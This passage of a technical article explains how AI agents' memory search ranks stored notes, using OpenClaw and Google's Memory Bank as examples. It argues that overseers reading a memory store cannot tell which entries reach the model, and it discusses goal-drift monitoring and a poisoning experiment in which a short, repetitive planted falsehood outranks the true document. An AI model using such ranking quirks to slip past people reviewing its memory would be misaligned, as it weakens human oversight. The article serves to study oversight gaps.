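# Retrieval ranking in AI agent memory: why reading the stored text does not show what the agent acts on

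## How does a stored memory reach the model?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it search the web, edit files or send messages, often over many steps. The model itself carries nothing over from one task to the next. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that turn input text into output text, and in most deployed agents those numbers stay fixed during use. The context, which is all the text the model receives at one step, varies. Developers who want an agent to recall a client's name, or a mistake it made last month, have it save notes outside the model and later put some of them back into the context.

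A memory entry is one saved piece of text, such as a preference or a lesson, and an agent's store is all of its entries. Many agents keep the store as ordinary sentences that anyone with access can read. AI safety researchers have welcomed this because people can read very little from a model's weights. But an entry affects the agent only at the steps where software copies it into the context. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, for example, it looks the name up in its context and its weights don't change, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. How much a person can learn about an agent by reading its store therefore depends on how the software selects entries to copy.

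### From a file to the context

OpenClaw is a convenient system to follow, because its developers document each step. It is a free, open-source personal agent that runs on its user's own devices and connects to messaging apps. It launched in late January 2026 and had 373,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by May, according to Agentic AI's *OpenClaw*, a third-party guide. Its memory consists of Markdown files, which are plain text with light formatting marks. The developers write in OpenClaw's *Memory overview* that there is "no hidden state", and in OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* they make it a design rule that a person can inspect and change every part of the memory with a text editor. The main files are these:

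- `MEMORY.md` holds durable facts, decisions and short summaries.
- `USER.md`, which is optional, holds the user's preferences, worded as instructions to the agent.
- Daily notes, with the date in the file name, hold observations and session summaries.
- `DREAMS.md`, also optional, holds reports that help people review changes to long-term memory.

A user can ask the agent to remember something, and the agent also adds to the daily note as it works. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw summarizes it, but first runs an extra turn, hidden from the user, in which the model saves anything important. A scheduled background process, which the developers call dreaming, later promotes some of this material to `MEMORY.md`. Its thresholds include how often past searches returned an item and how varied those searches were, so a note that ranks well in searches now has a better chance of a permanent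 place there later.

OpenClaw then cuts the files into chunks, which its search will rank. The default chunk size in OpenClaw's *Builtin memory engine* is 400 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so a chunk is roughly 300 English words. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 80 tokens, so a new chunk starts every 320 tokens, and a daily note of 2,000 tokens yields six chunks. One chunk may hold several unrelated entries, or the second half of a long one.

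Each chunk goes into an index, a database separate from the Markdown files. The index holds the chunk's words, for keyword search, and an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to the text so that passages it treats as similar get similar numbers. The database also records information that the files do not show, such as whether a chunk came from the owner, the agent or an untrusted source like a web page. OpenClaw's developers deliberately keep those labels out of the Markdown so that an attacker who plants a sentence there cannot also label it as trusted. This is a sensible defence, but it means that someone who reads only the files cannot see one of the inputs used to select chunks.

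The software searches the index only when it has a query, which is the text it compares with the stored memories. In OpenClaw, the model usually writes the query by calling a tool named `memory_search`, and it may skip the search if the conversation already seems to answer the question. Other systems can get a query without having the model write one. For Memory Bank, Google's memory service for agents, Google Cloud's *Fetch memories* suggests using the user's last message as the query.

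According to OpenClaw's *Memory search*, two searches then run in parallel, one for chunks whose embeddings are close to the query's and one for chunks that share its words. Each requests 200 candidates by default. The software merges the scores into a weighted sum and adjusts the result for each chunk's age and recorded importance. A second model or rule then reorders the candidates, a step called re-ranking. OpenClaw uses a fixed rule that ranks near-duplicates lower. The search company Elastic describes an agent memory in which a second trained model rescores the merged candidates instead. OpenClaw had an optional component that could also do this until version 2.0 removed it in August 2026, according to the personal notes published as *OpenClaw Memory System*.

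The system then returns only the k highest-ranked items and drops the rest, however close they came. This is called top-k retrieval. Values of k between 5 and 20 are common, and Memory Bank's default is 3. A returned item may be only part of the stored entry. In older versions of OpenClaw, a search result was a snippet of about 700 characters with its file path, line numbers and score, according to OpenClaw Lab's *Memory*, an unofficial copy of the documentation. The model can open the file at that place with another tool, `memory_get`, or answer from the snippet alone. An entry that reaches the model's context is called a delivered entry.

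Suppose a daily note from March includes the line "Check with Dana before giving any customer a price." In November, the user asks the agent to send a quote to a firm called Henderson. The model searches for "Henderson quote" and gets back eight chunks, all about Henderson. The March line contains neither word and ranks below those eight, so the model never receives it and sends the quote without checking with Dana. Anyone who opened the memory folder that morning would have found the rule. OpenClaw's developers warn that memory "does not enforce policy" and point users to approval settings for hard limits.

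### Files that load whole

Search is one common way to bring a memory into the context. The other is to load a whole file, with no query or ranking. OpenClaw loads `MEMORY.md` and `USER.md` this way at the start of a session, so if the rule about Dana had been in `MEMORY.md`, the model would normally have had it in November. The daily notes for today and yesterday also load when the user starts a new session with a bare `/new` or `/reset` command. Older notes have to be found by search. Memory Bank supports both methods through one operation. It returns the few entries closest to a search query if the developer supplies one, and otherwise returns every entry in the chosen scope, such as everything saved about one user.

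An agent is much easier to check when its memory files are loaded whole, because the text on the disk and the text in the context are nearly the same. However, if `MEMORY.md` outgrows its budget, OpenClaw leaves the file intact but truncates the copy that goes into the context. It also withholds the file from automatic loading when its records mark the contents as untrusted. A command lists the original and loaded sizes, and the software logs a warning for each file it excludes. When an incoming message closely matches trigger phrases attached to stored entries, OpenClaw can also add up to three of those entries to the context before replying, without showing them to the user. The developers restrict this to trusted, curated material, and daily notes never enter this way.

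Loading every memory uses context space on entries the task may not need, which is why Google recommends similarity search when there are many memories.

### The case for memory that people can read

The argument that text memory helps people oversee agents goes back at least to 2023, when the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that an agent which keeps its goals, plans and beliefs as readable sentences is easier to align with human intentions than an opaque neural network. People can explain what such an agent does by pointing to its reasons, much as they explain one another. They thought the rise of these agents should cut estimates of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI by roughly a factor of ten, partly because the agents are readable and partly because, in their view, language agents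 make it easier to specify a goal correctly and to keep the agent from learning the wrong one.

*A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) describes memories stored as text as interpretable and easy to edit, and says that memories stored in a model's weights can hold more information. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists practical problems with weights: it is hard to locate a fact such as a user's birthday in them, methods for deleting it are immature, and each new fact requires more training. For these reasons, most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect. The later survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) agrees that memories in weights are hard to audit and delete, and recommends that developers who use them in sensitive settings also keep edit logs and records of where the memories came from.

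*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) proposes as a safety principle that people should be able to interpret an agent's memories accurately, either directly or through summaries and questions in ordinary language. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) considers legal requirements that would let users view and correct what an agent has stored about them without digging through settings menus.

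Rohan Subramani, Rauno Arike and their co-authors make the fullest recent case for text memory in *angles of attack for continual learning safety*. It is part of their sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, which concerns agents that keep learning after release. They would like future agents to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by keeping memories in natural language that people can edit freely, and by reasoning about those memories visibly. They expect some memories to be more efficient in weights, but they want researchers to shift the balance towards text where possible.

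Plain files are also easier to inspect and edit than model weights. An operator can use git, the standard tool for tracking changes to files, to see every line the agent has added since last week and delete any that turn out to be harmful.

### What the overseer reads and what the model gets

An overseer might check a store for goal drift, a gradual change in what a deployed agent pursues, away from what people set it to do. For example, a purchasing agent instructed to find reliable suppliers might come to favour the cheapest offer after months of saving notes about good prices. If the weights, instructions and software have not changed, a lasting change in the agent has to come through something it saved, so the store is the obvious place to look. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes the related argument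 that transparency could help people detect bad values spreading through a long-term memory bank.

The overseer and the model do not get the same text. Let S be the searchable store, F the text that loads whole, and q the query at some step. After a single search, the model has F and top-k(S, q), the k entries in S ranked highest for q, while the overseer has F and all of S. Unless the index is out of date, reading all of F and S shows the overseer every saved entry that could reach the model, but not which entries did.

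This matters for the oversight argument because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a system interpretable if people can understand how it generates its outputs. A readable store meets that standard only if people also understand which sentences go into producing an action. In their main example, characters in a simulated town, a program selects the "important memories" from each day and gives them to the model, which then plans the next day. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* has a similar weakness. It presents visible memory as a way to give the human and the agent the same information, which is true when the whole file is loaded. When the store is searched instead, the human has far more text than the agent and no indication of which parts affect what the agent does.

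Subramani and his co-authors treat storage and retrieval as separate questions in their list of what makes a memory system interpretable, and they give a "hard-to-interpret search over the embedding space" as an example of bad retrieval. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the distinction would matter, in which a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because it "retrieves more strongly". Both texts may be legible, but a reader could not tell from the wording which one the agent will act on. Current products usually don't help. According to *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), users who can see a store at all see only its contents at one moment, not what the agent discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry.

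The personal notes on OpenClaw defend its design by saying that vector search, the search over embeddings, speeds up retrieval but "never owns the truth". That is right about storage, because anyone can rebuild the index from the files. It is less reassuring about behaviour, since for most daily notes the search determines which stored text reaches the model. The gap between what is stored and what the model receives is usually small for OpenClaw's two curated files, but for the daily notes it grows with use. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens a day for a year ends up with 2,190 chunks at the default settings, and a search that returns ten of them delivers less than half of one percent. The agent can search again or open a whole file, but only if something in its context prompts it to.

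## How does embedding similarity decide which entries come first?

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers whose length depends on the model, not the text. The small open model MiniLM outputs 384 numbers for each text, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large outputs 3,072.

The model processes the query and the entry separately. The software embeds each chunk when it indexes the files, perhaps months before anyone searches for it, and stores the vector. When a query arrives, the software embeds it and compares the result with the stored vectors. Search is fast because comparing two vectors takes only some multiplication and addition. The drawback is that no component processes the query and the entry together before this first ranking. For simplicity, the examples below treat each entry as a single chunk.

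### Computing the score

The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a query vector q and an entry vector d, each with n numbers:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (|q| × |d|)

Here |q| is the length of q (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers), and |d| is the length of d. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on direction. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

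Take a query (1, 0) and two entries, A at (0.8, 0.6) and B at (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so there is nothing to divide by:

- A scores 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8.
- B scores 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

A ranks first, and a search that returns one item drops B. If the query is (0, 1) instead, the scores swap and B ranks first, although the entries and their vectors have not changed.

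### Training fixes what counts as similar

Nobody gives the model a definition of similarity. Developers train it on examples, each made up of a query, a text that counts as relevant and some texts that do not, and they adjust the weights so that the relevant text scores higher. This is contrastive training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised dense retrieval with conterfactual contrastive learning*, give the standard loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small:

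loss = −log( exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) )

In this formula, s⁺ is the query's score with the relevant text, and the sum runs over its scores with the irrelevant texts. Suppose the training data marks B as relevant to the query (1, 0) and A as irrelevant. With the scores above, the loss is 0.80. Swapping the two scores would lower it to 0.60, so training pushes the model towards vectors that put B first.

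Which texts an embedding model treats as similar depends on its training examples. A widely used training set, MS MARCO, pairs questions typed into the search engine Bing with relevant web text. The embedding model Contriever learns from unlabelled text instead, by treating two pieces of the same document as a match and pieces of different documents as mismatches. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared Contriever with a version trained further on MS MARCO. It used nDCG@10, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant texts come near the top of the first ten results. On a standard question-answering test, Contriever scored 0.25 and the further-trained version scored 0.50.

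Neither kind of example does much to train a model to place "Check with Dana before giving any customer a price" near a search for "Henderson quote". A web page that answers a question is usually about the same subject as the question, but a rule may share no subject with the situation it applies to.

### Direct questions usually work

Embedding search does well when a query names its target. In *MEMOIR*, Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested plain cosine ranking on LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, and it recalled 86.40% of the context needed to answer them. It was weaker on LoCoMo, whose dialogues run to as many as 32 sessions. The share of supporting memories it placed in the top five was 11.92 percentage points lower than with their own retriever, which combines cosine with other signals.

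*LMEB* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 embedding models on 22 datasets of memory tasks. The best model averaged 61.41 out of 100 on nDCG@10. It also had the top scores on both of the chat benchmarks above, with 81.69 on LongMemEval, where the task is to find the right session, and 56.11 on LoCoMo, where the task is to find the right turn. EmbeddingGemma, with only 308 million parameters, scored 77.03 on LongMemEval, close to models more than twenty times larger. Across the 30 models, scores on the memory tasks correlated only weakly (0.27) with scores on a standard benchmark of ordinary document search, so a developer who picks a model from a general leaderboard learns little about how well it will retrieve an agent's memories.

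Embeddings can also be far better than keywords for retrieving stored facts. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) asked direct questions about facts a user had mentioned many sessions earlier, such as an allergy. A simple system using text-embedding-3-large answered 97.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.6% for one using BM25 keyword search.

These strong results justify using embeddings to look things up. They are much weaker evidence about whether an agent will receive a stored rule when it applies, because a user who asks about the allergy has already supplied most of the search terms.

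### A rule can apply without being similar

Li and colleagues designed their benchmark around that difference. Each of its 125 tasks has one stored fact and two queries. In their leading example, the user has a tree-nut allergy. The direct query asks about the allergy, and the indirect one asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer, but the request doesn't mention nuts or health. Connecting the request to the stored allergy requires knowledge about baking that neither text contains.

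The system that scored 97.6% on the direct queries retrieved the needed fact for only 6.4% of the indirect ones. When the researchers put the fact straight into the context, the same language model answered 84.0% of the indirect queries correctly, so it could usually make the connection once it had the fact. Six purpose-built memory systems scored at most 14.4% on the indirect queries, even though some could recall nearly every fact on request.

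The researchers started with 1,000 candidate tasks and threw out 700 in which keyword search or MiniLM found an obvious match between the fact and the query. The remaining tasks are hard by design, and many are about safety, so the 6.4% is not an estimate of how often ordinary requests go wrong.

Other tests suggest that the problem is worse for some kinds of constraint than for others. *TriggerBench* (June 2026), a benchmark, plants a constraint early in a conversation and ends with a harmless-looking message that should remind the assistant of it. It reports that, for several types of item, the constraint is about as similar to background conversation as it is to the final message. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) ranked the user's earlier messages by cosine on the same benchmark. The constraint came first in 71% of the items about logical consistency and 67% of those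 about safe coding, but in only 37% of those about time and 13% of those that required keeping track of a changing state. The conversations averaged only four to nine user messages, so 13% is about what random ordering would give. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) cites an accuracy of 51.62% on this benchmark for an assistant with ordinary retrieval, and attributes this to the lack of shared wording and meaning between the constraint and the final message.

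Embedding search seems especially likely to miss entries linked by a goal or a value. *Madeleine* (2026) tested whether a search starting from a later event would find the earlier remark that explains it. Two off-the-shelf embedding models left the remark out of their top ten results 10.9% and 12.9% of the time when the link was one of cause and effect, and 33% to 43% of the time when it was a goal or a value. In one item, a man takes salsa lessons for a cousin's wedding, and a month later he gets everyone dancing at an office party. One of the models ranked the remark about the lessons 39th. Training on examples of such links reduced the miss rates for goals and values to between 19.7% and 24.0%, but someone has to anticipate which links matter to provide those examples.

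This complicates oversight, because a person checking a store for goal drift would look for goals and values. They may easily find a stated goal that is comparatively hard for the agent's search to retrieve.

A conditional rule can also rank below text that only mentions its condition. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a character named Eldon does a private victory jig whenever the guildmaster gives him a thumbs-up. When asked whether Eldon would dance after a thumbs-up, the system retrieved one memory about Eldon's modesty and another about the guildmaster's thumbs-up, but not the rule about the jig. The model wrongly answered that a dance was unlikely.

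Similarity also does not indicate whether a rule is still in force. The entry "Ask before deploying this week" is just as close to a deployment request a year later, unless another part of the system accounts for the date.

### "Always ask" and "never ask"

Two instructions on the same topic can require opposite actions. "Always ask before deleting a file" and "Never ask before deleting a file" differ by one word. A person reading the store would see that this word reverses the instruction, but it often has little effect on the embedding.

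The NevIR benchmark tests whether retrieval models account for negation, using pairs of documents that differ only in a negation. Each pair comes with two queries, one matching each document, and a model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first both times. Random ordering would succeed on 25% of pairs. A model that largely ignores the negation ranks the same document first for both queries, so it can score below chance. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) found that text-embedding-3-small scored 16.2% and text-embedding-3-large 22.6%. The best model that encodes texts separately, GritLM-7B, reached 39.0%. Models that process the query and documents together did much better, up to 77.3%. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) found broadly the same gap between these two types of model across 20 models and several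 kinds of negation.

Newer embedding models still give nearly the same score to a document and a version that contradicts it. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reverse one claim in each document, producing about 63,000 pairs, and scored both versions against the same query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 56.0% of the pairs it retrieved, and a recent model from Jina did so in 52.2%, both close to the 50% expected by chance. The median difference in score was about 0.01. BM25 scored the original higher in 68.8% of pairs.

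The queries in that study were general topics, so neither version was a wrong answer, and the result shows only that embedding models barely distinguish the two versions. Despite BM25's advantage, keyword methods do not solve the problem of negation. On NevIR, where the query does depend on the negation, van den Elsen and colleagues measured only 2.0% for TF-IDF, another keyword method.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined instructions of the kind agents work with. A deployed program compared each rewritten instruction with the original and was supposed to flag any pair whose cosine similarity fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" scored 0.9608 against a version beginning with "Administer". The program did worst when "must" became "should" or a quantity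 changed, and both changes are easy to overlook in a list of saved rules.

Embeddings do contain some information about negation. Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. The two best of nine model configurations separated them fairly well, scoring 0.79 to 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though each condition had only ten pairs. In *NSFL* (2026), the embedding model BGE-Large got 25.6% of NevIR pairs fully right with ordinary scoring and 50.8% with a different way of combining scores, without any retraining. The vectors therefore held some information about negation that ordinary scoring used poorly.

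In an agent's memory, the harm depends on where the ranked list is cut off. If a store contains both "always ask" and an older "never ask", a search about deleting files will probably rank them close together. If the model receives both, it may notice the conflict. If it receives only one, a tiny difference in score determines which, and that difference may have nothing to do with which instruction the user meant to keep.

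### Short, early and literal

Embedding models also respond to features of a text that have little to do with its meaning. Fayyaz and colleagues measured several of these in controlled experiments using Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which people have annotated facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Albert Einstein", "educated at" and "University of Zurich". They turned the subject and relation into a question ("Where was Albert Einstein educated?"), with the object as its answer. Because the annotations showed which sentence held the answer, the researchers could build two versions of a document that differed in one chosen feature. They made 250 such pairs for each experiment and ran them through six embedding models.

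| Preference | Version that scored higher | Version that scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Short texts | The answer sentence alone | The same sentence followed by other sentences from the article |
| Early mentions | The answer sentence at the start | The same sentence at the end |
| Repeated names | The answer sentence plus two more that repeat the subject's name | The answer sentence plus two that do not |
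| Literal matches | The subject's name in the same form as in the query | Another form of the name, such as "United States" for "US" |

Both versions in every row contain the answer, so neither should rank higher in a search for it. The researchers compared the pairs using a t-statistic, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance. Dragon+, one of the strongest models tested, had a value of 16.62 for literal matches. The preferences for short texts, early mentions and literal matches were the strongest, and the preference for repeated names was weaker.

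Another experiment compared a document that contained the answer with one that only mentioned the subject. Most of the models preferred the document with the answer, but this preference was often weaker than their preferences for irrelevant features. Contriever without its extra training preferred the document that lacked the answer.

The preference for short texts probably comes from representing a whole document as one vector. Unrelated sentences contribute to the same numbers as the useful sentence and dilute its effect.

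The researchers then combined the preferences in one test. One document repeated the subject's name twice and added a sentence that mentioned the subject without answering the question. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, that sentence was only about the game's mixed reviews. The competing document named the publisher in a sentence with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. The six models scored the document with the answer higher in 0.4% to 2.4% of cases. The rate was also low for two retrievers with more elaborate designs, at 7.6% for ColBERTv2, which keeps a separate vector for every token, and 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, which was trained for reasoning tasks.

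To measure the effect on answers, the researchers added a false answer to the short, repetitive document. The embedding models almost always preferred this poisoned version to the document with the true answer. GPT-4o models performed 34% worse with the poisoned document than with no document. With the original version, which had no answer in it, they did about as well as with no document. The 34% drop therefore reflects the harm from a planted falsehood that ranks well, and ordinary bad rankings should do less damage.

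The researchers built these documents to make retrieval fail, and they used Wikipedia sentences rather than an agent's notes, but notes can easily take both shapes. An agent might write "Henderson called. Henderson wants an update.", which is short, repetitive and starts with the client's name. If it records the discount it promised Henderson halfway through a long entry about four other clients, the useful sentence is in the position that did so badly. A later search for "Henderson discount" could rank the note about the call higher, and a person reviewing the store would see nothing suspicious in the wording.

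### What makes the ranking unreadable

An overseer can print every vector in an index, but the numbers have no labels. Training adjusts all of them together to get the scores right, and nothing in that process ties any single number to a concept people have a name for. The overseer therefore can't look up one number to find out whether an entry is a rule, or whether the rule says "always" or "never".

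A single score is also ambiguous because it is a sum of many products, and different products can give the same sum. For the query (0.71, 0.71), the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 0.71, one entirely through the first number and the other entirely through the second. With thousands of numbers, there are many more ways to reach the same total. A score of 0.8 might reflect a shared topic, a similar style, a repeated name or an actual answer. On the texts Frias tested, a high score was better evidence of shared words than of shared meaning. All nine configurations separated close wording from distant wording almost perfectly, but their ability to separate agreement from contradiction ranged from slightly below chance to fairly good.

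Reading a long entry sentence by sentence does not show how it will rank either. Chen and colleagues note that a document's score is not a simple sum of the relevance of its passages, and they found that removing one passage at a time was a poor way to identify the one that mattered. There are more careful methods for explaining a score, but they require a specific query.

The most basic obstacle to judging an entry's rank from its text is that the rank depends on the query. The software gives each entry a vector when it indexes it, but the entry has no rank until the software compares that vector with a query. Entry A came first for one query and second for another, so it has no single rank. The rank also depends on the other entries in the store. An entry can keep the same score and still fall out of the top ten when the agent saves more notes on the subject.

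Anyone who has the index, the embedding model and the query can calculate the scores and see the order. An overseer who finds the rule about Dana could check where it ranks for "Henderson quote", but only if they knew the agent would search for those words.

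## What do chunking, blended scores and re-ranking change?

The examples so far gave each entry one chunk and one similarity score. In a working system, the chunk boundaries, the agent's search words and the later scoring steps can each keep a relevant rule from reaching the model, even though its stored text is unchanged.

### Chunk boundaries

Suppose an agent that handles payments keeps a file of notes about suppliers. One line reads "Pay supplier invoices as soon as they arrive." A few paragraphs later, another reads "Exception: hold everything from Hartley Foods until the dispute is settled." A person reading the file would connect the two. At OpenClaw's default settings, the first chunk covers tokens 1 to 400 and the second covers tokens 321 to 720. If the rule ends at token 310 and the exception starts at token 420, neither chunk contains both. A search for "pay supplier invoice" closely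 matches the rule but shares no words with the exception, so the agent could receive only the first chunk and pay Hartley Foods.

The overlap between chunks protects only short passages. If the software cuts at exactly these intervals, a passage of up to 80 tokens, or about 60 words, always fits inside one chunk. For a longer passage of L tokens, up to 400, the chance that some chunk contains all of it is roughly

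(400 − L) / 320

if the passage is equally likely to start anywhere. A rule and exception that together span 240 tokens therefore end up in different chunks about half the time. Larger chunks would separate fewer of them, but would also dilute each useful sentence with more unrelated text.

An edit elsewhere in the file can move the chunk boundaries. OpenClaw's developers note that inserting a line at the top of a memory file changes every chunk in it. Adding a phone number above the rule and its exception could therefore split them into separate chunks. Daily notes are less exposed because the agent mostly adds to the end. The risk is greater for undated topic files such as `suppliers.md`, which people edit in place and which OpenClaw searches instead of loading whole.

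Software updates also move chunk boundaries. OpenClaw now attaches a chunk that contains only a heading to the next chunk, and existing indexes rebuild automatically after the upgrade. This helps because a heading like "Only during the March sale" is useless without the lines under it. But the heading joins only that one chunk, so later parts of a long section can still reach the model without the heading that limits them.

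Even when a rule and its exception are in the same chunk, the model may not see both. When OpenClaw runs on the PostgreSQL database, it limits each result to 700 characters, less than half of a full chunk. The snippet may include the rule but omit the exception, and give the model no reason to open the file.

### The wording of the search

According to *OpenClaw Memory System Research* (2026), a set of notes on the source code as of March, the model gives OpenClaw's search tool a free-text query and can also set the number of results and the minimum score. The tool's description at the time included an instruction to search before answering questions about "prior work, decisions, dates, people, preferences, or todos". A request to send Henderson a quote doesn't clearly fall under any of these, so the model might not search at all. If it did, it might write "Henderson quote", "pricing rules"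 or "who approves prices". The last two are more likely to find "Check with Dana before giving any customer a price", but the model would need a reason to look for such a rule before writing either one.

An extra word in the query can keep a relevant chunk out of the keyword results. OpenClaw first looks for text that contains every word in the query, and accepts partial matches only if it finds none. The chunk with the rule about Dana contains "customer" and "price" but not "Henderson", so it only partly matches the query "Henderson customer price". Keyword search can still find the rule as long as no note contains all three words. Once the agent saves a note such as "Henderson, our oldest customer, asked about the price", the rule gets no keyword match for the same query. The embedding search could still find it, but its total score would be lower.

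Some systems also rewrite the query. *Search Improvements*, the documentation for a third-party memory plugin, describes an option in which a language model expands the query or drafts a hypothetical answer, and the software embeds that text. This could help with the quote, because a draft answer might mention prices or approval when the request did not. It also makes the search harder to repeat, because running the language model again might produce different text. An auditor would need the generated text as well as the agent's query.

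### Adding similarity and keywords together

OpenClaw's *Memory configuration reference*, as it stood in July 2026, gives these default weights for combining the two searches:

relevance = 0.7 × vector score + 0.3 × keyword score

The weights are a design choice that can change which entry ranks first. Suppose entry A has a vector score of 0.70 and a keyword score of 0.10, while entry B has 0.50 and 0.45. With OpenClaw's weights, A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.485. With equal weights, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.475, so B ranks first. OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, offers agent memory that lets developers set the weights for each request.

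The same OpenClaw reference gives a minimum score of 0.35. An entry that shares no words with the query scores zero on the keyword term, so it needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5 to qualify. If the rule about Dana had a similarity of 0.45 to "Henderson quote", the software would discard it even if the results had room for it.

BM25 keyword scores have no fixed maximum, so the software must convert them before adding them to cosine scores. An early version of OpenClaw did this conversion incorrectly. SQLite, its default database, reports BM25 scores as negative numbers, with better matches further below zero. OpenClaw converted them with 1 / (1 + max(0, BM25)), which turns every negative number into 1, so a match at −4.2 and a much weaker one at −0.5 both scored 1. OpenClaw's *fix(memory): preserve BM25 relevance ordering* corrected this and added a test that better matches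 score higher. Someone reading the stored notes could not have detected the fault or its fix.

Under OpenClaw's current conversion, an entry's keyword score depends on the other entries it is ranked against. OpenClaw caps the strongest keyword match at the best cosine score for that query and scales the others in proportion to their BM25 relevance. Suppose the best cosine score is 0.60 and a stored rule is half as strong a keyword match as the leading note. The rule's keyword score is then at most 0.30, which adds at most 0.09 to its total. If the agent saves a note that matches twice as strongly as the old leader, the rule's keyword score falls to at most 0.15, which adds at most 0.045.

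The plugin described in *Search Improvements* merges the two lists by position, a method known as reciprocal rank fusion, so it doesn't have to convert scores. The drawback is that the top entry in a list gets the same credit whether it leads by a wide margin or a narrow one.

OpenClaw's developers warn that SQLite and PostgreSQL can order the same notes differently because each uses its own text ranking. If the default embedding service fails, the search continues with keywords alone. If an operator has named a particular outside service and it fails, OpenClaw instead reports that memory is unavailable, which is less convenient but makes the failure visible.

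### An approval rule that ages

After combining the searches, OpenClaw adjusts the result for age and importance:

final score = relevance × 2^(−age in days / 30) × importance

The middle term halves a dated note's score every 30 days. The importance term uses an importance score that some memory workflows assign when they write an entry. If an entry has no importance score, the term has no effect.

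As an example with invented numbers, suppose a daily note contains the rule "Get approval from finance before paying any invoice over $5,000." Before paying an invoice, the agent searches for "invoice approval". The rule has a relevance of 0.80, and a note written today, "Approved the wording of the new invoice template", has a relevance of 0.45. Both have neutral importance. The table shows how the rule's score would compare with that of a similar fresh note as the rule ages.

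| Age of the rule's note | Rule's final score | Fresh note's score | Which ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0.80 | 0.45 | The rule |
| 25 days | 0.449 | 0.45 | The fresh note, barely |
| 60 days | 0.20 | 0.45 | The fresh note |
| 180 days | 0.01 | 0.45 | The fresh note |

At 60 days the rule is still the better match for the query, but it has lost three quarters of its score. Importance would have to multiply the score by four to make up for that.

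If the rule ranked second, the model would still receive it, because the July default returns six results. Six other notes have to outrank the rule to push it out. When the rule is 60 days old, any note with a relevance of 0.45 outranks it until that note is 35 days old, so six ordinary remarks about invoices in the past five weeks are enough.

The minimum score does not prevent this. OpenClaw checks the minimum before applying the age penalty, so the old rule remains eligible and can still appear if there is room. But from day 46, the penalty puts even a dated note with a perfect relevance of 1 below 0.35, so a note written today that barely meets the minimum ranks above it. The rule about Dana, written in March and needed in November, would keep less than 0.5% of its original score.

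The age penalty helps when newer notes correct older ones, as in the example OpenClaw's developers gave when they introduced it. The query was "what's Rod's work schedule?" and there were three notes. The best match, from September, said that Rod worked Monday to Friday, with a daily meeting at 10 a.m. and pair programming at 2 p.m. Two notes from February gave the meeting's new time, 2:15 p.m. The penalty cut the September note's score from 0.91, which had ranked it first, to 0.03, so the agent got the current meeting time first. However, only the September note gave Rod's working days, and nothing in the later notes suggested that those had changed. A file's age doesn't show which of its sentences are out of date. For a standing rule, the penalty is wrong unless someone has replaced the rule.

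This is also the easiest stage to predict from the files. `MEMORY.md`, `USER.md` and undated files in the memory folder keep their full scores, while files with a date in the name lose theirs at a known rate. An overseer who finds an approval rule in a daily note can tell that its score will fall and can move the rule. They still need to know which version of the software is running, because the age penalty was off by default in the July reference and on by November. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), the release notes for August, also lists a fix that extended the penalty to dated files in subfolders. If an agent already had the penalty on, a rule in such a file could have kept its full score for months and then had it drop sharply after the update.

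### Removing near-duplicates

The next step reorders the candidates to reduce repetition. Daily notes often repeat themselves, and without this step five results might all describe the same router configuration. OpenClaw uses maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, which builds the list one item at a time. At each turn it picks the candidate d with the highest value of

λ × relevance(d) − (1 − λ) × (greatest overlap between d and any item already picked)

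OpenClaw sets λ to 0.7, which favours relevance over variety. It measures overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both.

A measure based on shared words cannot tell a repetition from a contradiction. "Always ask before deleting a file" and "Never ask before deleting a file" have six words each and share five, so their overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. Suppose the first has a relevance of 1.00 and the second 0.95, and a note about backups has 0.70 and shares no words with either. MMR picks "Always ask" first. For the second place, the two remaining candidates score:

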